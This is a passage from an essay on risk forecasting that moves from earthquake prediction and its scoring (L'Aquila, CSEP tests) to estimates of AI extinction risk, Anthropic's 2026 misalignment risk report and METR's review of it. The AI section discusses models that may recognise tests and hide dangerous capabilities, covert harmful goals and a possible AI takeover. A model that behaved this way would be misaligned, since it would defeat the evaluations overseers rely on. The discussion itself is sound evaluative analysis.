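Jordan and three colleagues answered the critics in an editorial, which the Seismological Society of America summarised in *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014). They presented short-term forecasts as part of a wider effort to improve safety. They argued that people who fear forecasts will cause panic or fatigue underestimate the public's ability to recognise a reliable source and make sensible decisions. They accepted that the uncertainties are hard to explain, but concluded that "not communicating is hardly an option".

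The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Long-term preparations should not depend on the latest figure, but a family deciding where to sleep tonight can use it. In L'Aquila, official silence would also have left people with Giuliani's predictions. But a published probability might not have helped, because a family told that the chance was 1 in 10,000 might also have stayed in bed. John Mutter, an American seismologist who refused to sign the open letter supporting the defendants, said that people "just want clear advice on what they should do". Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the experts' analysis had been technically correct and the acquittals appropriate, but that seismologists must also take responsibility for how they communicate. A number would probably have been most useful with advice, such as to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor if the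 house is old and weak.

### Preparing without a date

Italian scientists had already given L'Aquila a serious warning in the national hazard map of 2004, which marked the area around the city as one of the most dangerous in the country. For each place, the map shows a level of shaking that the ground has a 10% chance of exceeding within 50 years. Earthquakes had largely destroyed the city in 1461 and 1703. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown the map at the meeting on March 31, with L'Aquila in purple for the highest hazard, and that he would say the same again.

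The map used zones where earthquakes had happened before, so it did not depend on knowing which fault would break. Geologists had only roughly mapped the Paganica fault, which caused the earthquake, and it was missing from the national database of faults. Some places close to the fault shook harder than the map had indicated, partly because the map did not account for the way certain soils amplify shaking. But it was accurate enough to show where buildings needed to be strong.

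The international commission considers strict building codes and rules for strengthening old buildings the most effective protection a community can adopt. The cost-loss rule helps explain why. If an earthquake like the one in 2009 comes about every 1,200 years, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − e^(−50/1,200), or about 4%. For the weak building in the table, the expected loss over that time is 4% of $100,000, or about $4,000 per resident. If strengthening the building would save everyone in it, the work is worth up to that much, even before counting injuries, damage or other earthquakes. Leaving the same building for a day when the risk is 0.01% is worth only $10 per person.

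A building code mainly protects people in new buildings. The 2004 map became the basis for Italy's code only in 2008, a year before the earthquake, and many of L'Aquila's buildings were centuries old. Even Vittorini's block, built of reinforced concrete, dated from 1962.

Two earthquakes the following year showed how much difference strong buildings can make. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed many people and caused immense destruction in Haiti, where scientists had expected large earthquakes but people had not built for them. In February, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile, which enforces high safety standards. It released about 500 times as much energy but did far less damage for its size.

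## Estimates of AI catastrophe and assurances of low risk

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI as low. AI is misaligned if it acts on goals its developers did not intend. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The public heard a reassurance and a warning in quick succession, as people in L'Aquila had. Both claims need evidence, but they could both be right, because the report covers only the models of July 2026 and Hubinger's estimate covers a decade.

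### Estimates of extinction

Other people have also estimated the risk of AI catastrophe. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the tournament's results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

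| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38%, middle half from near zero to 1% |
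| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |

These figures are hard to compare because the periods differ. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% in a decade would mean about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4). If nearly all the danger fell in the next ten years, the risk by 2100 would be little more than 10%. The survey also counted disempowerment, which people could survive.

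Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. When Grace's team asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined.

Everyone in the tournament forecast the same event over the same period, yet the AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability at least 100 times that of the superforecaster at the 25th. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Superforecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, but that doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

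### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. Forecasters can believe what they like, but a government that restricts AI burdens people and owes them an explanation. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, officials would ask for evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability and conclude that none works for extinction caused by AI.

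Most risk estimates start from similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have compared human extinction from AI with the industrial revolution, deadly accidents and the extinction of animal species. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

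A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger ones, much as seismologists do with the Gutenberg-Richter law. They also used data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters use the computing power of the human brain to estimate when AI will match people, but these estimates rest on weak assumptions and have no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

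Forecasters can defend an estimate of AI catastrophe by pointing to their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecast about aliens. They also argue that scoring cannot expose people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true figure, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

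This figure is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which involve rare events. If they answered the same questions, and a judge looked only at those where the second forecaster said 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough. Detecting a gross exaggeration would take even fewer. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen if the estimate is right, but almost certainly none will if the real chance of each is one in a million.

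Scoring forecasts can reveal exaggeration if there are hundreds of resolved questions about rare events. But someone who does well on those questions may still be bad at judging the risk of extinction. The lack of comparable cases is therefore the strongest part of the argument, and the objection to using track records depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field of AI safety or take up forecasting. Scoring may also raise the estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a number near the top of the range.

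The point about who becomes a forecaster is plausible, but the point about scoring is weak. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to penalise forecasts that were too low, so the lowest forecast will score best in any surviving record of extinction forecasts. A high estimate can also reflect honest uncertainty. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should say about 5%, because about 5% of such cases would end in disaster.

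Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

### Deciding without a reliable number

A government that rejects every estimate of AI risk still has to choose a policy, even if it chooses to leave companies alone. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that the uncertainty also applies to the effect of restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader is right, because "likely to increase"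 is also a risk estimate, and no past cases or tested theory support it.

The rule for deciding which precautions were worth taking at L'Aquila shows how much the choice of risk estimate matters. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion, so the measure is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.00125 percentage points. That is about one part in 300 of the risk if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, and one part in 2,400 if the AI experts' 3% is right.

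On either figure, the most important question is whether the measure reduces the risk at all. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate what would happen under different policies.

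Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when billions of lives are at stake, multiplying them by even a tiny probability can seem to justify drastic measures, including ones that would backfire. Their warning is a good reason to demand evidence that a measure works before adopting it, but not to treat the risk as zero.

Sarma and colleagues suggest planning for serious scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. This avoids false precision, but planners still need a rough idea of what is plausible. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan and not for an alien invasion because they think the war is far more likely.

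Forecasters can also make predictions that others can score about events that would precede a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is possible for AI milestones. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both concern capabilities, so someone who predicts them correctly may still be wrong about whether people will keep control.

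A dated claim about harm would be a closer test. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. That window runs from March to September 2027, but "could potentially" means the claim won't be proved wrong if no takeover happens by then, and "may" had the same effect in his forecast about code. A probability that AI will seize a stated number of computers by a stated date would be much easier to score.

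### What Anthropic's assurance rests on

Anthropic's assurances have become slightly less comforting over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which had Hubinger as one of its two internal reviewers, called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's rating for misalignment later rose from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader who sees only "low" could easily miss the increase.

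Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that misalignment the company knows about would cause little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere.

Anthropic gives four arguments for that last claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether they together support "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are of one another.

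Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability of hidden misalignment, and each of four arguments divides the odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 81 and the probability drops to about 1%. If one mistake would undermine all four, they count as a single argument and the probability drops only to 25%.

The four arguments may share a mistake that Anthropic lists among its limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The shared mistake would weaken some of the arguments more than others, so the right figure in the example probably lies between 1% and 25%.

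### METR's review

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk had been low in July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

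These judgments are consistent. A conclusion can be probably true even if the report defending it adds little evidence. How much it adds depends mainly on how often the same methods would have produced a rating of "low" if the risk had been high. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods give "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low:

| How often the methods give "low" when the risk is high | Chance that the risk is high after a rating of "low" |
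|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% |

In the case shown in the top row, the reader learns almost nothing. Given METR's doubts, nobody should assume that the bottom row applies to Anthropic's report, because that would treat a failure to find danger as proof of safety.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one whatever its goals, so METR could accept the rating without settling whether the models were misaligned.

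Such an assurance goes out of date as capabilities grow. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, they nearly doubled between mid-July and October 20, when METR published its review. METR's reason for agreeing is also little reassurance about the next ten years, when Hubinger and many others expect AI to become far more capable.

The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

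METR had much more access when it assessed a different risk, that AI would automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. The new threshold may be better, but the change makes the two reports harder to compare.

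METR doesn't approve everything Anthropic sends it. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. That may be a sensible reason for secrecy, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgment.

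### Who speaks and what people hear

At L'Aquila, the official who reassured the public recorded his television interview before the experts met. The minutes of their meeting appeared only after the earthquake, so residents could not compare the interview with what the experts had discussed. Anthropic wrote down its claims and their limitations in advance, and METR published its criticism in its own words, so anyone can compare the claims with the criticism.

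Unlike the Italian panel, however, Anthropic was rating its own products, and it did so shortly before a share sale. METR is more independent, but its staff have views too. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move from Anthropic to METR and warned that humanity "may not survive this transition". Someone with that fear is unlikely to be too easy on Anthropic, but could be too quick to see danger. Benton's warning gives no probability, so it is as hard to score as a rating of "low".

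The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also leaves out part of what Hubinger said, though here the omission makes the message more alarming. It includes only the long-term danger, although Hubinger had also said that current risks were low. A section heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both METR's questions about the methodology and its conclusion that risk is low, but the heading's word "affirms" sounds firmer than a best guess.

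People can interpret the same numerical estimate differently, but a number makes it easier to see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. They would reserve that word for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. Without numbers, two people who both call the risk "low" may never discover that one means 1% and the other 0.001%.

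Franzen gives no probability but tells readers not to worry much about AI killing everyone, because people who use AI to oppress and kill others are a greater concern. Franzen may be right about which danger deserves more attention, but that would not show that the chance of extinction is small.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can't prevent an earthquake. The evacuation at Haicheng reduced the number of deaths, but the earthquake still came, so others could check the warning. A warning about AI may prevent the catastrophe itself if it persuades companies or governments to act, which would make the warning harder to check.

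Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the difficulty with the example of an asteroid. Suppose astronomers found one on course for Earth and everyone was certain that a mission could deflect it. The chance of an impact would be close to zero, but only because people were going to launch the mission. It would be absurd to cancel the mission because the risk was so low.

A forecaster can estimate the risk of AI disaster with and without a particular policy, so the reader went too far in concluding that such probabilities are useless. With asteroids, scientists can estimate what would happen if nobody acted. The reader argued that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a useful product. Nobody can say exactly how much of this work counts as preventing a catastrophe.

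Let p be the chance of catastrophe if people ignore a warning, q the chance if they heed it, and h the chance that they heed it. The overall chance is

P = (1 − h)p + hq

If p is 20%, q is 2% and h is 50%, then P is 11%. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly say 20%, 11% or 2%, depending on whether they were asked for p, P or q.

Reports differ on whether Hubinger's estimate is conditional. Maxwell writes that the danger applies "without proper safeguards", but Franzen reports the figure without that condition. If the estimate is conditional, and Hubinger thinks proper safeguards are possible, the overall estimate could be well below 10%.

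If no catastrophe happens, people who raised the alarm can claim that the warning worked, and sometimes they will be right. To make that claim testable, they need to say in advance which actions would reduce the risk and by roughly how much. Then, if nobody takes those actions and no catastrophe occurs, they cannot credit the warning.

An assurance can also change the outcome. The reassurance at L'Aquila kept some families indoors. A company that believes its models are low-risk may let them do more with less supervision, which could make the assurance less true than when the company wrote it. Alarms can increase the risk too, because a company that hears powerful AI is close may hurry to build it before its rivals do.

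### What would count against each side

Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to settle the dispute. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly. Someone who now thinks this figure and Hubinger's 10% are equally likely to be right should, after those ten years, lower the chance that Hubinger's is right only from 50% to 47% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9995)). Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

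Better tests could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could train some models to have hidden harmful goals, mix them with ordinary models, and give them all to a team that doesn't know which are which. The share of harmful models the team missed would help fill in the left-hand column of the table on METR's review. If the team found nearly all of them, and then found nothing in several generations of much more capable ordinary models, people with high estimates should lower them. Anyone who didn't would need to explain what evidence could change their mind.

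If the team missed many of the harmful models, an assurance based on similar tests would lose much of its support, even if no model had yet hurt anyone. Researchers could also re-examine the models of July 2026 with better tools, but only if Anthropic keeps them available. Finding severe hidden misalignment would count against the company's claim that it was very unlikely. It would not by itself show that the overall risk had been high, because METR based its agreement mostly on the models' limited capabilities. To show that, researchers would need to find that the models had been far more capable of causing a catastrophe than anyone had realised.

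Narayanan and Kapoor say that they object to the present state of the evidence and that it could in theory change, though they don't expect it to. A group of forecasters with a good record on hundreds of questions about smaller AI harms would be a reason to reconsider their position, especially if the forecasters independently reached similar estimates of extinction risk and could explain them.

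## How seismologists test forecasts

Seismologists judge forecasts largely by how they perform on smaller earthquakes. Over the past two decades, they have scored forecasts of hundreds of small and moderate earthquakes under rules agreed beforehand. Before that, they relied on expert panels that examined one alarming prediction at a time.

### Two predictions before a panel

The main American panel is the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which began in 1976 and advises the director of the USGS. According to the USGS, the council's charter requires the chairman and at least half of the members to come from outside the agency.

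In January 1981 the council examined a prediction by Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines. Brady had studied rock bursts, in which the walls of deep mines suddenly shatter, and thought that earthquakes began in the same way on a larger scale. Hough (2010), in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*, describes how Brady saw the warning pattern off Peru after a magnitude 8.1 earthquake there in 1974. The details kept changing:

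| Date of the prediction | Expected magnitude | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| August 1977 | 8.4 | Late 1980 |
| June 1978 | 9.0 to 9.4 | Late October to November 1981 |
| April 1981 | 8.2 to 8.4, then above 9 | June 28, 1981, for the first earthquake |

The council spent two days asking Brady for the equations that led from the theory and data to these dates. He eventually produced a simple one, in which the warning pattern lasts longer before larger earthquakes. Members noticed that it contradicted the prediction. By Brady's account, the pattern had lasted about eight years before a much smaller earthquake in California in 1971, but only seven years had passed in Peru. The council concluded that nothing in the data or theory supported the predicted times, places and magnitudes.

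Peru's government had asked for this evaluation and could now relax, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted*. But when the USGS official John Filson visited Lima that June, hotel bookings were at about a third of normal, and many people who could afford to leave had left for the weekend. June 28 passed without an earthquake. Brady had already moved the date to July 10, and Filson worried that someone who could keep moving the date would eventually be right. Brady withdrew the prediction on July 20.

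Nine years later Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, on December 2 or 3, 1990, give or take two days. He chose those dates because the Moon and Sun would then pull unusually hard on the Earth's crust. The council at first declined to evaluate his forecast, as it had most of the 300 predictions it had received since 1977. The USGS asked for a full evaluation only in late September, after months of press coverage.

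A working group of the council required five things of any prediction: a place, a magnitude, a time, a probability and a scientific basis. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993), in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, reproduce its report. The group had to piece Browning's prediction together from newsletters, talks and interviews, but the result was specific enough to test. It then checked the claim in several ways:

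- The December tide would be only 0.6% stronger than one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and neither had brought a significant earthquake.
- The dates that Browning had previously marked as dangerous matched earthquakes and eruptions no better than chance.
- The ordinary chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the area in any two days was about 1 in 60,000.

Browning's prediction covered five days and included earthquakes as small as magnitude 6.5, which raises the usual chance to about 1 in 8,000 if b is 1. His claim of 50% was therefore about 4,000 times the usual chance. The group said that a prediction should influence public policy only if it came with credible evidence that the chance was well above usual, and Browning's did not. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck anywhere on Earth between November 25 and December 10. By then, Missouri homeowners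 had spent almost $22 million on earthquake insurance, and school closures had kept up to 40,000 students at home.

Both panels reached sound conclusions, but the absence of the predicted earthquakes is little evidence of that. A large earthquake was very unlikely in either window, so a panel that rejected every prediction unread would have been right too. The panels' reasons, such as the contradiction in Brady's equation and the earlier tides, are better evidence. METR likewise had to judge Anthropic's risk report on its reasoning, because there was no record of outcomes to score.

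A panel can expose a bad argument, but it has more trouble choosing between two reasonable ones. If one credible model gives a 2% chance of an earthquake next month and another gives 4%, the panel can't tell which is better calibrated through questioning. It can only tell by comparing a long series of each model's forecasts with the earthquakes that occurred.

### Handing over the forecast

In 2001 a group of Californian researchers working on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) began to collect a series of forecasts. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) explains that the group hoped competition between models would be more useful than negotiating a single consensus model. In the first contest, modellers used only data from before 2006 to forecast California's earthquakes for the next five years. RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of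 Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which has run tests in California, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the western Pacific, and worldwide.

A group that enters a CSEP test hands over its forecast before the test period starts. For a five-year test, this can be a table of numbers. For daily forecasts, the group installs its software at a testing centre, which runs it every day as new earthquakes are recorded. Either way, the group cannot adjust anything after seeing how well its forecasts are doing.

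CSEP divides the region into cells, which in California measure 0.1 degrees on each side, or about 11 by 9 kilometres. Forecasters state how many earthquakes they expect in each cell and magnitude band during each period. CSEP also decides beforehand which official catalogue it will use to count the earthquakes. Each earthquake in the catalogue belongs to exactly one cell, one band and one period, so nobody can widen a limit to count a miss as a hit, as people could when scoring the VAN telegrams.

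### Counts, places and magnitudes

CSEP first checks whether each forecast is consistent with what happened. The number test compares the total forecast with the actual count. Suppose a model forecasts 111 earthquakes and 97 occur. If earthquakes were independent, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, here about 10.5. The actual count is 1.3 standard deviations below the forecast. Chance could easily explain that gap, so the model passes.

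Two similar tests check the forecast's locations and magnitudes. In the location test, a computer uses the forecast to simulate thousands of earthquake catalogues and calculates how well the forecast fits each one. The model fails if its forecast fits the real catalogue worse than nearly all of the simulated ones.

Passing these tests does not show skill. A reference forecast based on long-run averages might pass them all, and so might a model that is slightly worse. To compare two models, CSEP uses the likelihood, which is the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. For a cell where the model expects λ earthquakes and n occur, the Poisson formula gives

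ln L = n ln λ − λ − ln(n!)

Subtracting the same expression for the reference forecast gives the model's gain, also called information gain:

gain = n ln(λ_model / λ_reference) − (λ_model − λ_reference)

Take a cell where the reference expects 0.01 earthquakes and the model expects 0.05. If one earthquake occurs there, the model gains ln 5 − 0.04 = 1.57. If none occurs, it loses 0.04. The reward is about 39 times the loss, but empty cells are far more common than cells with an earthquake. The model comes out ahead only if such cells produce earthquakes more than 0.04 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.5% of the time. Over 1,000 cells of this kind, the totals would be:

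| Earthquakes in 1,000 cells | Reward (n × ln 5) | Loss for raised expectations | Model's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as the reference expects | 16.1 | 40 | −23.9 |
| 25 | 40.2 | 40 | +0.2 |
| 50, as the model expects | 80.5 | 40 | +40.5 |

A modeller therefore cannot improve the score by raising every number on the map. Raising the expected number of earthquakes in some cells and lowering it by the same total in others carries no overall penalty, but the modeller then loses points for every earthquake in a lowered cell. On average, modellers score best when they report the rates they believe.

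These gains use natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.69 converts them to bits. Dividing a total gain by the number of earthquakes and raising e to the result gives an average probability gain per earthquake.

### Missed earthquakes and alarm coverage

Methods such as M8 declare alarms instead of expected numbers of earthquakes, so seismologists often judge them with a Molchan diagram. The horizontal axis shows the share of the whole region and period under alarm, and the vertical axis shows the share of earthquakes that the alarms missed. Declaring no alarms covers 0% and misses 100%, while a constant alarm everywhere covers 100% and misses none. Random alarms fall, on average, on the straight line between those two points, so if they cover 30% of the space and time, they miss about 70% of the earthquakes. A method with skill misses fewer earthquakes for the same coverage, so it lies below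 the line.

The same plot works for probability forecasts. A seismologist declares an alarm wherever the probability is above some threshold, plots the result, and lowers the threshold step by step until the points form a curve. The curve shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed events across all thresholds, so no one has to choose one.

Seismologists weight the area that alarms cover by the share of earthquakes expected there under the reference forecast. If alarms cover 10% of a country's area but 60% of its earthquakes normally happen there, catching 60% of them takes no skill. Those alarms therefore count as 60% coverage, which puts the method back on the no-skill line.

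### Five and ten years in Italy

CSEP began its Italian experiment on August 1, 2009, less than four months after the L'Aquila earthquake. In the first step, described in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010), researchers compared the long-term forecasts with past earthquakes to see how the tests worked. *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts for Italy* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) reports the main results, which came from testing forecasts against earthquakes that occurred after the experiment began.

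Four models produced a new forecast every day for five years, during which 97 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. The reference was the set of long-run rates behind the 2004 hazard map, adjusted to include aftershocks. ETES is another version of ETAS, and STEP is a different way of forecasting aftershocks:

| Model | Forecast count ÷ actual count | Test of place | Total gain | Average probability gain per earthquake |
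|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS | 1.14 | Pass | 290.0 | About 20 |
| STEP, Italian settings | 0.86 | Fail | 106.7 | 3 |
| STEP, global settings | 1.24 | Fail | 105.7 | 3 |
| ETES | 342 | Fail | −32,291 | Near zero |

ETAS gave the earthquakes about 20 times as much probability as the reference did, averaged in this way. But the reference was easy to beat with daily forecasts, because its rates stay the same after a large earthquake. The biggest increase came at the start of a 2012 sequence in the Emilia region that killed 27 people. The comparison with STEP is more informative, since both models account for aftershocks. ETAS still did between six and seven times better per earthquake than the better STEP model, which forecast aftershock zones that were too small.

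ETES forecast more than 33,000 earthquakes because of a bug in its software. Its developers corrected the bug during the 2012 sequence, and the new version seems to work well, but CSEP's rules did not allow them to substitute it. If groups could replace a failing version whenever they found a fault in it, the record would contain only versions that had not failed yet.

CSEP originally failed a model if a correct model would do that badly by chance less than 5% of the time. Taroni and colleagues lowered this threshold to 1%, because real earthquakes cluster, which makes tests based on the Poisson formula too strict. Their reason is good, but at 5% the STEP model with global settings would have failed the number test too. The paper prints the exact probabilities, so readers can apply either threshold.

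The five-year forecasts were for earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and only 14 occurred. Ten belonged to the 2012 sequence, and five fell in a single cell. Of 18 models compared with the reference, only one, which used a map of known faults, clearly beat it. It gained 10.8 points, an average probability gain of about 2.2 per earthquake. Two others gained less than half a point each, and the remaining 15 scored below the reference. Several of the weakest used local differences in b, the Gutenberg-Richter slope, to find dangerous places. Their results are a reason for caution about methods that looked promising on past data, but they do not refute the idea that b falls before a large earthquake, as it did at L'Aquila.

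One of these b-value models ranked 17th out of 19 by likelihood but second under a score based on betting. It had forecast most of the earthquakes well and a few terribly. The likelihood score doesn't limit how much a forecaster can lose on one event, while the betting score does. Which score is better to use therefore depends on how much damage one terrible forecast would do.

CSEP planned to evaluate the models again after ten years. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues did so in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* and found that the rankings had stayed stable. They reported that the best models used more than a century of earthquake records as well as information about faults, but that no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

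### Eleven years in California

The most informative long-term model in the first Californian contest was HKJ, named after Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. Kagan and Jackson also criticised VAN and the Parkfield prediction. HKJ takes the locations of past small earthquakes and spreads each one over the surrounding area, on the assumption that larger earthquakes will mostly happen in the same places.

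Other researchers then combined HKJ with rival models, and some of these hybrids scored significantly better than HKJ on past earthquakes. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested the hybrids on the earthquakes of 2011 to 2020. None was significantly more informative than HKJ. With only 40 target earthquakes, a small improvement could have gone undetected, but the large improvements from the retrospective test did not recur.

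CSEP also ran 27 next-day models in California between August 2007 and August 2018, producing over 50,000 forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 95% of the models were consistent with the earthquakes' magnitudes and two-thirds with their locations, but only a quarter with their number. Bayona's earlier *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* reported, from preliminary results, that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods.

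Newer models did better than older ones, and so did models that learned from smaller earthquakes. This is direct evidence that forecasting has improved, which a collection of famous predictions could not provide. Bayona and colleagues report in their supplement that system failures permanently destroyed some of the forecasts, and that CSEP had to retire STEP because of a software licence. The surviving forecasts are now public in *A Benchmark Database of Ten Years of Prospective Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts* (2025), so anyone can compare a new model with them. That comparison is no longer fully prospective, because the earthquakes have already happened.

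### Forecasts by machine learning

Machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data without being told what to look for, has produced many new claims to test by these rules. In 2023 a team at the University of Texas at Austin reported on a seven-month trial in China in which its AI made weekly forecasts. The AI forecast 14 earthquakes to within about 200 miles, missed one and gave eight false alarms.

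Many reports said the AI had predicted 70% of earthquakes. But it caught 14 of 15 earthquakes (93%), and 14 of its 22 alarms were right (64%). The 70% figure would match 21 correct weeks out of 30, if the team also counted seven weeks in which the AI correctly forecast no earthquake.

Suppose that no two alarms fell in the same week, and no two earthquakes did. The AI then had alarms in 73% of the 30 weeks and missed 7% of the earthquakes. Random alarms covering as many weeks would miss 27% on average, and would catch at least 14 of the 15 earthquakes about 2% of the time. So the timing looks better than luck, and the AI also had to get the place roughly right. However, a circle with a radius of 200 miles is larger than Italy, and earthquakes cluster, so some weeks and places were more likely than others. The trial was in real time, which makes it stronger evidence than most. A fair test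 would check whether ETAS did as well over the same weeks.

Most studies of machine learning forecasts have tested them on past earthquakes, and Zhang and colleagues found many of these tests too easy to pass. They warn that AI researchers often treat forecasting as simply sorting days into "earthquake" and "no earthquake". If a large earthquake strikes on one day in 1,000, a program that always answers "no earthquake" is right 99.9% of the time.

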